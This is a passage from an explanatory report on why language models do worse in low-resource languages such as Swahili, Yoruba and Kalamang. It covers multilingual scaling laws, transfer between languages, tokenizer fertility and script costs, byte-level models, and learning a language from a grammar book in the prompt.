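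Some low scores had little to do with how well the model could read the language. When given XCOPA questions in Quechua and Haitian Creole, GPT-3.5 often said it didn't understand the language if the worked examples in the prompt were in English, but almost never did if the examples were in the same language as the question.

### A scaling law, worked for Swahili

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Most such laws describe English. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments, with models of 10 million to 8 billion weights, to fit one that covers other languages and mixtures of them:

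```
loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D = S(target) + τ1·S(language 1) + τ2·S(language 2)
    + τ3·S(language 3) + τ4·S(all other languages)

S = x                                    if no text repeats
S = U·[1 + (1 − e^(−λ(x/U − 1))) / λ]    if text repeats
```

*N* is the number of weights in the model, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. *D* is the effective amount of data in the target language. Text in other languages counts towards *D* at a discounted rate τ, which can be negative if a language harms performance in the target language. *S* reduces the value of repeated text. In *S*, *x* is the number of tokens the model trained on, *U* is the number of distinct tokens, and λ determines how fast repetition loses its value. The researchers adjust the loss so that the tokenizer doesn't affect comparisons between languages.

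For models trained only on Swahili, the fitted law is:

loss = 62.2 ÷ *N*⁰·²⁶ + 247 ÷ *D*⁰·²⁶

For a model with a billion weights trained on one pass through the 770 million tokens in MADLAD-400, the size term is 0.28 and the data term is 1.21, which add up to a loss of 1.49. The table compares some ways to lower the loss. The value of λ (0.5) and the discount for other languages (0.1) are assumptions, chosen to show how the formula behaves.

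| Training | Effective Swahili tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.77 billion | 1.49 |
| One pass, with a model ten times as large | 0.77 billion | 1.37 |
| One pass, plus 10 billion tokens in other languages | 1.77 billion | 1.26 |
| Four passes | 1.97 billion | 1.23 |
| One pass through ten times as much Swahili text | 7.7 billion | 0.95 |

Training on ten times as much text lowers the loss by 0.54, while making the model ten times as large lowers it by only 0.13. Repeating the available text can't make up for the missing text, because with this λ any number of passes counts as three at most.

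The Swahili fit gives an *E* of zero, which would mean that a large enough model with enough data could predict Swahili perfectly. No human language is that predictable, and the same method gives English an *E* of 0.67. The fit therefore summarizes the experiments reasonably well, but its predictions for far larger amounts of Swahili data are doubtful.

The formula contains no term for data share. To see how much other languages matter, Longpre and colleagues compared versions of the formula on training runs they had not used to fit it. Counting only text in the target language explained 70% of the variation in loss, averaged over eight languages. Adding the text in all other languages raised this to 98%. These figures cover differences between training runs in the same language, so they don't show how much of the gap between Yoruba and English comes from data.

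### How a related language helps

A small share of training data can produce better performance in a language like Catalan, which has close relatives with much larger shares, than in a language without such relatives. This is because of transfer, in which a model applies what it learned in one language to another. For example, the Spanish and Portuguese words for "house" are both *casa*. If a tokenizer gives the word a single token, what a model learns about that token in Spanish is available when it reads Portuguese. The two languages also build sentences in similar ways, so a model trained on a little Portuguese mostly has to learn the differences. A fact learned from a Spanish page can then help it answer a Portuguese question.

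Longpre and colleagues measured transfer by training models on equal parts of two languages. They counted how many tokens each model needed to predict the target language as well as a model trained on that language alone. If the model needs twice as many tokens in total, the second language has neither helped nor hurt, and the pair scores zero. If it needs fewer, the score is positive. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other experiments.

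Closely related languages helped each other, as with Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay. A shared script and a shared language family each improved the scores, and script had the larger effect. But an average second language slowed learning even when the scripts matched. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, against −0.39 for pairs with different scripts.

Relatedness also only partly explains which languages helped which. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 target languages in the main results, and Hebrew, which has few close relatives in the table, was among them for 11. How much one language helped another didn't predict how much it was helped in return, except when the two shared both family and script.

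Starting from a multilingual model gives a small language a clearer advantage. In another experiment, the researchers took a model already trained on 420 languages, trained it further on one of them, and compared it with a model trained on that language from scratch. The multilingual model stayed ahead until the new training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Swahili has less than a billion distinct tokens in MADLAD-400, so a developer would run out of text long before training from scratch became the better choice. Transfer from other languages explains only part of the lead, because the multilingual model had already trained on a trillion tokens, including about 14 billion in the target language for most of the languages compared.

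### Competition for a model's capacity

Languages also compete, because a model has a fixed number of weights in which to store what it learns about all of them. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the "curse of multilinguality". Longpre and colleagues added the number of training languages, *K*, to their scaling law to measure it:

loss = *E* + *A* × *K*⁰·¹¹ ÷ *N*ᵅ + *B* × *K*⁻⁰·⁰⁴ ÷ *D*ᵝ

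*D* is the number of tokens in each language. Quadrupling the number of languages multiplies the size term by 1.16, because more languages share the same weights. It multiplies the data term by 0.95, because training on one language helps a little with the others. To quadruple the languages without reducing performance in any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then has 32% less text, and transfer from the other languages compensates.

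These experiments gave every language in a mixture an equal share of the data. Commercial models are trained on unequal shares, which affects the result. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) increased the number of languages in a model with three billion weights from 25 to 400. When the languages kept their natural proportions, English benefited from large related languages such as German and French. The study concludes that the curse of multilinguality comes more from limited capacity and the quality and distribution of the data than from the number of languages. The two studies are compatible, since a language with a tiny share of the data takes little training away from the others.

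### Swahili and Yoruba in current models

The gap has become small in the strongest models, at least on exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for developers, gives scores on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects in 42 languages. The figures below are percentages of each model's own English score.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
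|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* listed five older models at 64.7% to 89.5% for Swahili and 46.1% to 78.9% for Yoruba. It used a different translation of the questions, so comparing the two editions doesn't measure progress exactly, but the translation is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

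The amount of data still seems to predict the order of the scores. By the shares Longpre and colleagues used, MADLAD-400 has more Bengali than Swahili, and about twelve times as much Swahili as Yoruba. Scores follow the same order for three of the four models, with Bengali and Swahili tied for Fable 5.2. Yoruba's disadvantage is also largest in Haiku, the smallest tier of Claude models, as one would expect if languages compete for capacity.

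Percentages of an English score can make a gap look smaller than it is. If Haiku 5.5 answered 88% of the English questions correctly, 87.0% of that score would be 76.6% in Yoruba, and its errors would almost double, from 12% to 23.4%. If Fable 5.2 answered 93% correctly in English, its errors would rise only from 7% to 8.4% in Yoruba. Anthropic also leaves out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the models didn't answer, up to 1.7% for any score. Fable 5.2's gap in Yoruba is only 1.5%, so the missing questions could change it noticeably.

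Developers differ in how much they report about performance by language. Anthropic first reported the gap between English and low-resource languages in its system card (a document on a model's testing) for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results on Global-MMLU and on a test in Indian languages, and warns that output quality varies by language. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no section on performance by language.

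Independent tests cover more languages and kinds of task. The South African company Lelapa AI and its collaborators developed AfroBench, which has 15 tasks and 22 datasets in 64 African languages. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) reports a clear performance gap on AfroBench and attributes it to uneven data and digital representation. This finding seems less encouraging than Anthropic's table, but the two cover different languages and tasks, so they can both be right.

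### Writing the language, and questions written in it

A model needs to read Yoruba to do well on the Yoruba questions in Global-MMLU, but it answers only by choosing a letter, so the test doesn't show whether it can write Yoruba that a native speaker would find natural. The models also reasoned at maximum effort for every score in the table, and may have done so in English.

Results from 2023 show that models can rank differently on reading and writing. On XCOPA, GPT-4 averaged 89.7% across languages, while mT5-Base, an older and much smaller model trained specifically for the task, scored 49.9%, about what guessing would achieve. When Ahuja and colleagues tested the models on writing news summaries, GPT-4 scored 19.7 and mT5-Base 28.1. This doesn't prove that mT5-Base wrote better, because the score measures overlap with the wording of a reference summary, which favours a model trained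 on similar summaries. The result still illustrates why writing needs its own tests, preferably judged by native speakers.

Translated questions can also understate the gap between English and other languages. An English exam on American law or history still tests those subjects when translated into Yoruba, so a model can answer it with knowledge from English pages. A question about Yoruba proverbs or Nigerian exam rules may depend on facts that appear on few pages in any language. So a gap that has almost closed on translated questions could remain wide on questions that Yoruba speakers write themselves. Translation can exaggerate the gap too, because a model that reads the language perfectly can still lose points on a clumsy or wrong translation.

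This matters less when the answer is in the text. Four of MEGA's tests asked models to find answers in a passage. On two of these, GPT-4 averaged 68.3 points on XQuAD, whose questions are translations from English, and 71.5 on TyDi QA, whose questions come from native speakers. The two tests cover different languages and passages, so the similar scores are only weak evidence that questions from native speakers aren't harder to read.

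### From correlation to cause

Training experiments give the best evidence that more data in a language causes better performance. Longpre and colleagues controlled how much text each model received, so other differences between languages can't explain the fall in loss. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a given drop in loss doesn't produce a fixed increase in correct answers. It is also hard to establish how much of the gap in test scores between languages comes from data, because nobody knows exactly how much text in each language a commercial model was trained on.

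Labelling errors can badly distort the page counts for small languages. Dataset builders use software to identify the language of each page. Suppose a collection has a billion English pages and 50,000 Yoruba ones, and the software mislabels one English page in 10,000 as Yoruba. The Yoruba set will then include 100,000 English pages, which is two-thirds of its total. Random errors usually weaken a correlation rather than create one, but these errors inflate the counts for the smallest languages most, so the real gap in data between Yoruba and English would be larger than the labels suggest.

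A language's official share leaves out text mixed into data labelled as English. Ahuja and colleagues note that even mainly English collections contain hundreds of millions of tokens in other languages. In a corpus with nine trillion tokens labelled English, if one in 10,000 of those were really Swahili, that would add 900 million Swahili tokens. If Swahili's official share were 0.01%, this would nearly double the model's exposure to it. Some of this text probably appears beside its English translation, as in phrasebooks and language lessons. A model may learn more per token from these pages than from ordinary prose, because they show directly which words correspond.

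A model can also score well in a language that it has barely learned. The Swahili words *benki*, *polisi* and *kompyuta* come from English, and names of people and places are often the same in both languages. A model can therefore infer part of a question's topic from words like *polisi* and *Nairobi*. Borrowed words and a shared alphabet help most in languages that resemble English. Many of these languages also have large data shares, so some of MEGA's correlation may reflect resemblance to English.

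MEGA's test questions may also have been in the training data. GPT-4 could fully describe three of the four datasets used to calculate the correlation and partly describe the fourth, and all four could be read online. The researchers suspect that this inflated the scores and that the real gap between English and other languages was wider than they measured.

Finally, a token count doesn't measure the quality of the text. A billion tokens of news, novels and conversation should teach a model more than a billion tokens of badly translated product pages, which language identifiers may not filter out. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* lists data quality among the limits on multilingual models. Data quality may also help explain the recent progress in Yoruba. Anthropic describes the data for Claude Fable 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic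 text, but doesn't give any language's share. The higher scores could come from more or better Yoruba text, stronger transfer or larger models, and the published figures don't separate these explanations.

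## How tokenizers and scripts affect performance

Languages with little training text usually take more tokens per word, because a tokenizer builds its vocabulary from frequent strings. A low score in Amharic could therefore come from a lack of Amharic text, a tokenizer that breaks Amharic words into fragments, or both. The cause matters because a developer can change a tokenizer more easily than find another billion words of Amharic.

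### Fertility and parity

Researchers use two main measures of how many tokens a language needs:

```
fertility = tokens in a text / words in the same text
parity    = tokens in a text / tokens in its English translation
```

The Swahili sentence "Ninakupenda" means "I love you". If a tokenizer splits it into four tokens and gives each of the English words one, Swahili has a fertility of 4 tokens per word and English a fertility of 1. The parity, which is the ratio of tokens for the whole sentence, is 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3, because one Swahili word expresses the same meaning as three English ones. Comparing fertility alone would make Swahili appear to need four times as many tokens.

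Fertility is useful for comparing two tokenizers on the same text, but it misleads when languages differ in how much meaning a word carries. The tokenizer in *BHARATI* (2026), built for Indian languages, averages 1.04 tokens per word in Hindi and 2.62 in Tamil. The study links this difference to grammar, since Tamil joins strings of endings into long words. A Tamil text therefore doesn't necessarily take two and a half times as many tokens as its Hindi translation.

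Word counts also depend on how words are counted. *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2023) splits text at spaces, while *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (Stollenwerk, 2023) leaves punctuation out of the count. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words. Parity avoids these problems, but it requires a translation, and a wordy translation can raise the parity value.

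### The cost of a letter

When a tokenizer has no merges for a script, the number of tokens depends on how many bytes UTF-8 uses for each character.

| Script | Used for | Bytes per letter | Tokens for a six-letter word without merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Latin | Swahili | 1 | 6 |
| N'Ko | Manding languages of West Africa | 2 | 12 |
| Ethiopic | Amharic | 3 | 18 |
| Adlam | Fulani | 4 | 24 |

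A common six-letter English word is often a single token, so an Adlam word of the same length can take 24 times as many tokens. Comparing words of equal length slightly overstates the disadvantage for Ethiopic, whose words are shorter because one character usually stands for a consonant and a vowel together.

Developers partly decide which scripts are broken into bytes. Stollenwerk's tokenizer for GPT-SW3, a model for the Nordic languages, has tokens for enough characters to cover 99.99% of its training text and writes the rest as bytes. This leaves room in the vocabulary for longer pieces of common words. A script that makes up less than 0.01% of the text could have all its characters written as bytes.

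In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured fertility on translations of the same sentences. The figures below are for GPT-5's tokenizer. The last column shows how many words fit in a 128,000-token context window (the text a model can take in at once).

| Language | Script | Tokens per word | Compared with English | Words in 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.22 | 1.00 times | 105,108 |
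| Hausa | Latin | 1.64 | 1.35 times | 77,821 |
| Swahili | Latin | 1.87 | 1.54 times | 68,386 |
| Zulu | Latin | 2.75 | 2.26 times | 46,565 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 8.97 | 7.36 times | 14,272 |
| Manding | N'Ko | 10.86 | 8.92 times | 11,781 |

A tokenizer with a different vocabulary can encode the same text in far fewer tokens. Amharic takes 3.04 tokens per word with Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer, about a third as many as with GPT-5's. N'Ko still takes 7.47 tokens per word with Qwen 3's tokenizer, the best of the 11 that Somide compared.

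### Price, context and computation

If a language has a parity of 3, a user who pays by the token pays three times as much for the same content. The context window holds a third as much content, and the model takes about three times as long to write an equivalent answer because it produces one token at a time.

Somide calculates these penalties from the ratio of fertilities, which treats a Zulu word as equivalent to an English one. The correct measure is parity, which multiplies that ratio by the ratio of word counts. If a Zulu translation had 30% fewer words than the English original (a figure assumed for illustration), Zulu's parity would be 2.26 × 0.7, or about 1.6. The same correction would leave N'Ko at 6.2, so word length can't fully account for the largest penalties.

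The effect on computation is less simple. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, state that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost and time of training, because a model compares every token with every other token in its window. These comparisons are only part of the work, however. In the formula that Ali and colleagues use, the cost of processing each token is roughly proportional to:

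1 + *s* ÷ 6*h*

Here *s* is the number of tokens the model processes together and *h* is its width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. (The formula leaves out a small term for vocabulary size.) With a width of 4,096, lengthening a text from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens multiplies the total computation by 2.15, and going from 100,000 to 200,000 multiplies it by 3.6. In training, developers usually cut text into windows of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens means twice as many windows and twice the computation. Doubling the tokens therefore quadruples the computation at most, and approaches that limit only when the window is very long.

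In a more typical case, Ali and colleagues found that training on German documents took up to 68% more computation with a tokenizer built for English than with a multilingual one.

### Fertility and test scores

Ahuja and colleagues found in MEGA that scores fell as fertility (the number of tokens per word) rose, and several later studies looked for the same pattern in African and Indian languages. Lundin and colleagues tested it with school and professional exam questions in 16 African languages. They fitted a line relating accuracy to fertility for each of ten models in each of five subjects. All 50 lines sloped downwards, and 24 were statistically significant. After a correction for the number of tests, 12 remained significant, with accuracy falling by 8 to 18.5 percentage points for each additional token per word.

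Ten of those 12 slopes belong to four fairly small open models: Phi-4, Pixtral 12B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Aya 23 35B. None belongs to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Fertility therefore seems to predict scores better for small models than for large ones. Small models might be worse at handling fragmented words, or they might have learned less about the languages that tokenizers fragment.

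Across 15 African languages, Somide found almost no linear correlation (0.039) between GPT-4o's average accuracy on three tests and the fertility ratio, which is the number of tokens per word relative to English. GPT-4o scored 59.3% in Amharic, which has a ratio of 7.36, but only 37.0% in Wolof, which has a ratio of 1.52. Somide's explanation is that GPT-4o's training data contained a fair amount of Amharic and very little Wolof. This is plausible, although OpenAI hasn't published the amounts. With only 15 languages, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of the tokenizer.

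By contrast, *IndicDBBench* (2026) found that the higher a language's parity, the further models' scores dropped from their English score. It tested how well models turn questions into database queries in five Indian languages and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The correlation was 0.59 across 24 pairs of model and language, but these pairs aren't independent, since the same six language varieties recur for every model. Across the six varieties, the correlation was 0.70 and not significant, and it fell to 0.47 without Hinglish. Llama also did much worse in Hindi than in English even though its tokenizer handles Hindi fairly efficiently.

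Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that none of these correlations can separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the data. But their results include two models that share a tokenizer, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. V3 scored 34.4 points lower in the African languages than in English, while R1 scored 22.9 points lower. R1's gap was about a third smaller, even though both models split the text in the same way.

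### Experiments that change only the tokenizer

Training two models on the same text with different tokenizers isolates the tokenizer's effect. Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) did this in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* with versions of BERT, an early and much smaller kind of language model that learns to fill in hidden words. For each of five languages, they trained one model on Wikipedia with a tokenizer made for that language and another on the same articles with a tokenizer shared by 104 languages. They also compared these models with existing ones that had language-specific tokenizers and more training text. The table gives the percentage of questions about a passage that each model answered exactly right.

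| Language | Own tokenizer, more text | Own tokenizer, Wikipedia | Shared tokenizer, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 68.3% | 67.7% | 64.1% |
| Finnish | 69.9% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Indonesian | 66.8% | 73.1% | 67.0% |
| Korean | 74.2% | 72.8% | 68.9% |
| Turkish | 60.6% | 56.2% | 55.3% |

The difference between the first two columns comes mainly from more text. The difference between the last two comes from the tokenizer and ranges from 0.9 points in Turkish to 6.1 in Indonesian. The existing Indonesian model ignored capital letters, which may explain its low score. The tokenizer mattered more than the text in Arabic and Korean, but less in Finnish and Turkish. Across all the tasks, models with the dedicated tokenizer did better in 38 of 48 comparisons. Their advantage was smallest in labelling words by part of speech, which all the models did well.

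Ali and colleagues extended this approach to next-token prediction models with 2.6 billion weights each, trained on English, German, French, Italian and Spanish with different tokenizers. Average accuracy was 39.4% with GPT-2's English tokenizer and 41.4% with the best multilingual one. The gap was larger on some tasks, but the researchers trained only one model per tokenizer, so some of the gap could be due to chance differences between training runs. They conclude that low fertility may be necessary for good performance but is not sufficient.

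In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, the largest controlled study so far, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models using 54 tokenizers and measured how well each model predicted text in 31 languages. They used bits per byte, which is the model's loss divided by the length of the original text in bytes, so lower values are better. This allows a fair comparison between tokenizers because the number of bytes stays the same however a tokenizer splits the text.

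Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training data made predictions in that language worse, and this held for all 31 languages. The choice of tokenizer tended to matter more for languages with a smaller share of the data. Training the tokenizer on all 31 languages instead of the six largest improved predictions in 30 of them and made no measurable difference to English.

Giving small languages even more of the vocabulary hurt them. Meister and colleagues reversed the usual allocation, so that the languages with the least text for training the model had the most for training the tokenizer. Tamil received the largest share, and its bits per byte rose by 0.267, the largest increase of any language. They suspect that the models had too little text to learn the additional tokens. If a Tamil word occurs 200 times in the training data, a token for the whole word occurs only 200 times, while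 the pieces it replaces may occur thousands of times in other words. Consistent with this explanation, the damage to Tamil fell by about half when the models trained on a larger collection without repeating any documents.

The study also suggests that part of fertility's apparent effect comes from the amount of training text. Developers usually train a model on a fixed number of tokens, so a model whose tokenizer needs fewer tokens for the same text trains on more text overall. When Meister and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the link between compact tokenization and better predictions remained significant under only one of their four methods.

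They also found that the language of a text accounted for 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte. This doesn't prove that data matters far more than the tokenizer. Much of the variation could come from the scripts themselves, because an English letter takes one byte and a Tamil character takes three. Bits per byte is suitable for comparing tokenizers within a language, but not for comparing languages.

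Better prediction doesn't necessarily lead to better answers, and there is less evidence about answers. In *AdaptTok-Indic* (2026), a model's average test score rose from 52.3 to 58.5 in Hindi and from 49.4 to 56.9 in Bengali with a tokenizer designed around the structure of Indian scripts, while English stayed at 68.4. The study reports only averages, not the results of individual training runs, and doesn't claim that the tokenizer caused the gains.

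High fertility alone evidently doesn't stop a large model from understanding a text. Qwen3-32B solved English arithmetic problems almost as well with one token per character as with normal tokens, even though splitting English this way gives it a fertility of about five, nearly twice Zulu's with GPT-5's tokenizer. But Qwen had learned English from an enormous amount of text in normal tokens, and only the test questions were split. A model whose tokenizer breaks Amharic mostly into bytes must learn the language's words from those fragments. For languages with little training text, a poor tokenizer probably does most of its harm during training.

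### One language in two scripts

A language with two scripts offers a way to separate the script from the vocabulary and grammar. Bambara, a Manding language of Mali, takes 2.41 tokens per word in Latin letters according to Somide, while the corresponding N'Ko text takes 10.86, or 4.5 times as many. N'Ko letters take two bytes where most Latin ones take one, so bytes explain only about a factor of two. The rest comes mainly from missing merges. (The N'Ko text may be in a written standard shared by several Manding languages, in which case the words are not exactly the same.)

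Token counts don't show whether a model understands a text better in one script than in the other. A difference in an existing chatbot's scores would also be hard to interpret, because the chatbot was probably trained on much more Bambara in Latin letters than in N'Ko. A cleaner test is to train models on the same documents in both scripts.

Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026), in *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, did this by romanizing text (converting it to Latin letters). They trained small models on the original text and on two romanized versions, one in plain letters and one that adds accents to preserve distinctions. Each version had its own tokenizer. The scores below are averages over five tasks, such as identifying a sentence's topic or finding names in it.

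| Language | Original script | Plain Latin letters | Latin letters with accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 80.3 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Russian | 81.8 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Chinese | 78.4 | 74.1 | 76.3 |

For Arabic, Hindi and Russian, the script made almost no difference. A model receives text as numbers in any script, and with a suitable tokenizer it can learn equally well from either set. Chatbots' trouble with rare scripts therefore probably comes from a lack of tokenizer merges and training text, not from the scripts themselves.

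Romanization hurts performance on Chinese because it merges words that the characters keep apart. The characters for "mother" (妈) and "horse" (马) both become "ma" in plain letters. Accents separate them as "mā" and "mǎ", but "matter" (事) and "city" (市) are both "shì" even with accents. Japanese had a similar problem, with scores falling 3.2 points in plain letters and 1.3 with accents. The losses were larger when models labeled individual words than when they judged whole sentences, where the context usually shows which word is meant. Vietnamese, which already uses Latin letters, lost little even without the accents that mark its tones.

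Romanization could still help a language with little text if it has a close relative in another script. For example, the word for "book" is किताब in Hindi and کتاب in Urdu. These share no characters, but they look nearly the same in Latin letters, which should make transfer easier. Ebing and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such benefits. Their own models were trained jointly on six large, mostly unrelated languages and did not benefit from a shared alphabet, averaging 75.8 with romanized text and 76.9 with the original scripts.

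These results come from models trained on romanized text from the start. Converting a Hindi question to Latin letters for an existing chatbot may save tokens, but the chatbot was probably trained on much less Hindi in that form.

### Models that read bytes

If tokenizers cause much of the gap between languages, models without a tokenizer should have a smaller gap. A byte-level model reads all text as single bytes, so no language has better merges than another. Some researchers train such models from scratch, while others convert existing models, as in *Bolmo* (2025). Other models read text as an image instead of as symbols.

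Splitting text into bytes also favors some scripts over others. A six-letter word takes 6 bytes in Latin letters and 24 in Adlam, so Adlam is still at a disadvantage, although a smaller one than if each Latin word were a single token. *The Right Byte First* (2026) examines UTF-16, a text encoding that uses two bytes for most characters, as an alternative for multilingual models. Latin, N'Ko and Ethiopic letters would then take two bytes each, which would make Latin text twice as long and Ethiopic text a third shorter. Adlam letters would still take four bytes each.

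Byte-level models have done well in work on very rare languages. *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing* (2026) describes a system that divides words into meaningful parts and labels each part, as linguists do when they document a language. The researchers built it on ByT5, a byte-level model with 580 million weights, partly because earlier work had found that ByT5 did better at this labelling than T5, a similar model with a tokenizer. They also tried Qwen 3 0.6B, a model of about the same size with a tokenizer, and got poor results. This is only weak evidence that tokenizers are a handicap for rare languages, because Qwen also differs from ByT5 in its design and training, and because dividing words into parts is a task on which access to individual letters should help most.

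A fairer test would give models the same content in each form. *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (2026) takes this approach, comparing tokens, bytes and images of text on matched translations. It also trains a new tokenizer for each set of languages, so that an existing tokenizer's poor coverage of a language can't influence the comparison.

Ordinary chatbots already provide a rough test of whether removing the tokenizer would help with some scripts. According to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), the tokenizers of three current models encode most characters in Lao, Khmer, Burmese, Armenian and Amharic byte by byte, so the models already work as byte-level models for these scripts. A byte-level model trained on the same small amount of Burmese would see much the same input, so it might perform about the same. Any improvement would have to come from a design better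 suited to bytes, or from training on bytes in every language.

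## Learning a language from a grammar, a word list or a few examples

Only developers can change a model's tokenizer or training text, but users can put a dictionary, a grammar or a set of translated sentences into the prompt when the model barely knows a language. Researchers call this in-context learning because the new information is in the prompt and the model's weights stay the same. It could help many small languages. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that more than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, though most have very little text for training.

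### Words, forms and rules

The prompt has to supply words, their forms, and rules for combining them. In Kalamang, a Papuan language of eastern Indonesia, "the dog ate the fish" can be written *bal se sor-at na*. A word list gives *bal* (dog), *se* (roughly "already"), *sor* (fish) and *na* (eat), but not the ending *-at*, which marks the thing eaten, or the rule that the verb comes last.

A reader can translate this sentence into English from the word list alone, because a dog is more likely to eat a fish than the reverse. Guessing this way wouldn't work for "the dog saw the child", because either could have seen the other. Writing even the first sentence correctly in Kalamang takes all three kinds of information.

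### The Kalamang test

In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this ability, in which a model translates short sentences between Kalamang and English in both directions. They chose Kalamang because it has almost no presence on the web, so a model should know very little of it beforehand. The model is given a comprehensive grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences, according to *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on handling long texts.

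The researchers scored translations with chrF, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference translation. It cuts both texts into overlapping runs of one to six characters and compares them. A later version, chrF++, also compares single words and pairs of neighbouring words. For each length of run, let *P* be the share of the model's pieces that appear in the reference and *R* the share of the reference's pieces that the model produced. The score combines them, giving more weight to *R*, and averages over the lengths:

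```
score = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)
```

A perfect match scores 100 on both chrF and chrF++, but neither measures meaning. If the reference is "the dog ate the fish", the translation "the fish ate the dog" scores about 75 on chrF and 78 on chrF++, because nearly all the short pieces of text match.

In the original test, the best model scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, and a human linguist scored 57.0. That model could take in only part of the book at a time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a context window of a million tokens, took in all of it and scored 59.1. The Kalamang test then became a common measure of how well models use long prompts. *MiniMax-01* (2025), for example, reports results with half the book (about 81,000 tokens) and with the whole book (about 133,000).

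The claim that Gemini outperformed a human is weak. Aycock and colleagues note that each direction had only 50 short, easy test sentences, and that the linguist may have learned from them while translating. Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and estimated a standard deviation of about 3 points for scores in this range, which is more than the 2.1 points between Gemini and the linguist. But the gain from the materials is far too large to be chance, since GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 without materials and 58.2 with the grammar and sentence pairs.

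### Examples and explanations

A grammar book contains explanations of the rules and hundreds of translated examples, and either could explain the gain. Aycock and colleagues separated the explanations from the examples by hand and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash different parts of the book. They merged the test sentences into a set of 100 and scored the results with chrF++.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
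|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five examples for each word of the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Most of the benefit came from the examples. Adding more than 80,000 words of explanation to them made no difference to translation into English and improved translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points. A prompt of about 800 words, with examples chosen for their resemblance to the words in the test sentence, produced better translations into Kalamang than the whole book did.

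Giving the model only the explanations worked better than giving it nothing, but this may be because the explanations include Kalamang words. Across all their prompts, Aycock and colleagues could predict the score from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, and no prompt with explanations did significantly better than its vocabulary predicted. Testing the explanations alone is also a somewhat unfair test, since grammar writers build their explanations around examples. Comparing the examples with the whole book avoids this problem.

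The glosses that accompany many of the book's examples improved translation into Kalamang, but they may have helped mainly by supplying word meanings rather than grammar. A gloss is a word-by-word analysis that gives the meaning of each word and labels grammatical markers, such as the object marker *-at*. Gemini scored 26.6 with the examples reformatted as plain sentence pairs. Adding the glosses raised this to 33.7, almost as high as with the whole book, and adding a word list to the plain pairs instead had about the same effect (34.7).

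The results were similar for two languages that Gemini already knew to some extent. The whole book lowered its score for translating into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2, while the examples alone lowered it only to 25.8. In Nepali, no part of the book made much difference. Learning from the Kalamang examples also doesn't require a large model. Aycock and colleagues trained NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the Kalamang book's sentence pairs for an hour. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, matching Gemini when given the whole book, but only 28.6 into English.

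Grammar was more useful for tasks about grammar. When the researchers asked Gemini to pick the original Kalamang sentence over a version with the words rearranged, it did best with the book's examples and a summary of the language's features, such as word order. Adding the summary raised accuracy by up to 3% over the examples alone. The same combination scored highest at predicting glosses, but only slightly. It got 46.1% of word parts right, against 45.4% with the examples alone, and the test had only 97 sentences.

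A short, relevant explanation can also help with translation. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a model translated a phrase from Manchu, a language of northeastern China. It wrote "go to the water" when given a brief grammar excerpt, but correctly wrote "go by water" when a longer excerpt explained that an ending in the phrase can mark a means of travel. This is only one example, but it suggests that part of the difficulty of using a whole grammar book is finding the relevant passage.

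### A harder test in Kanuri

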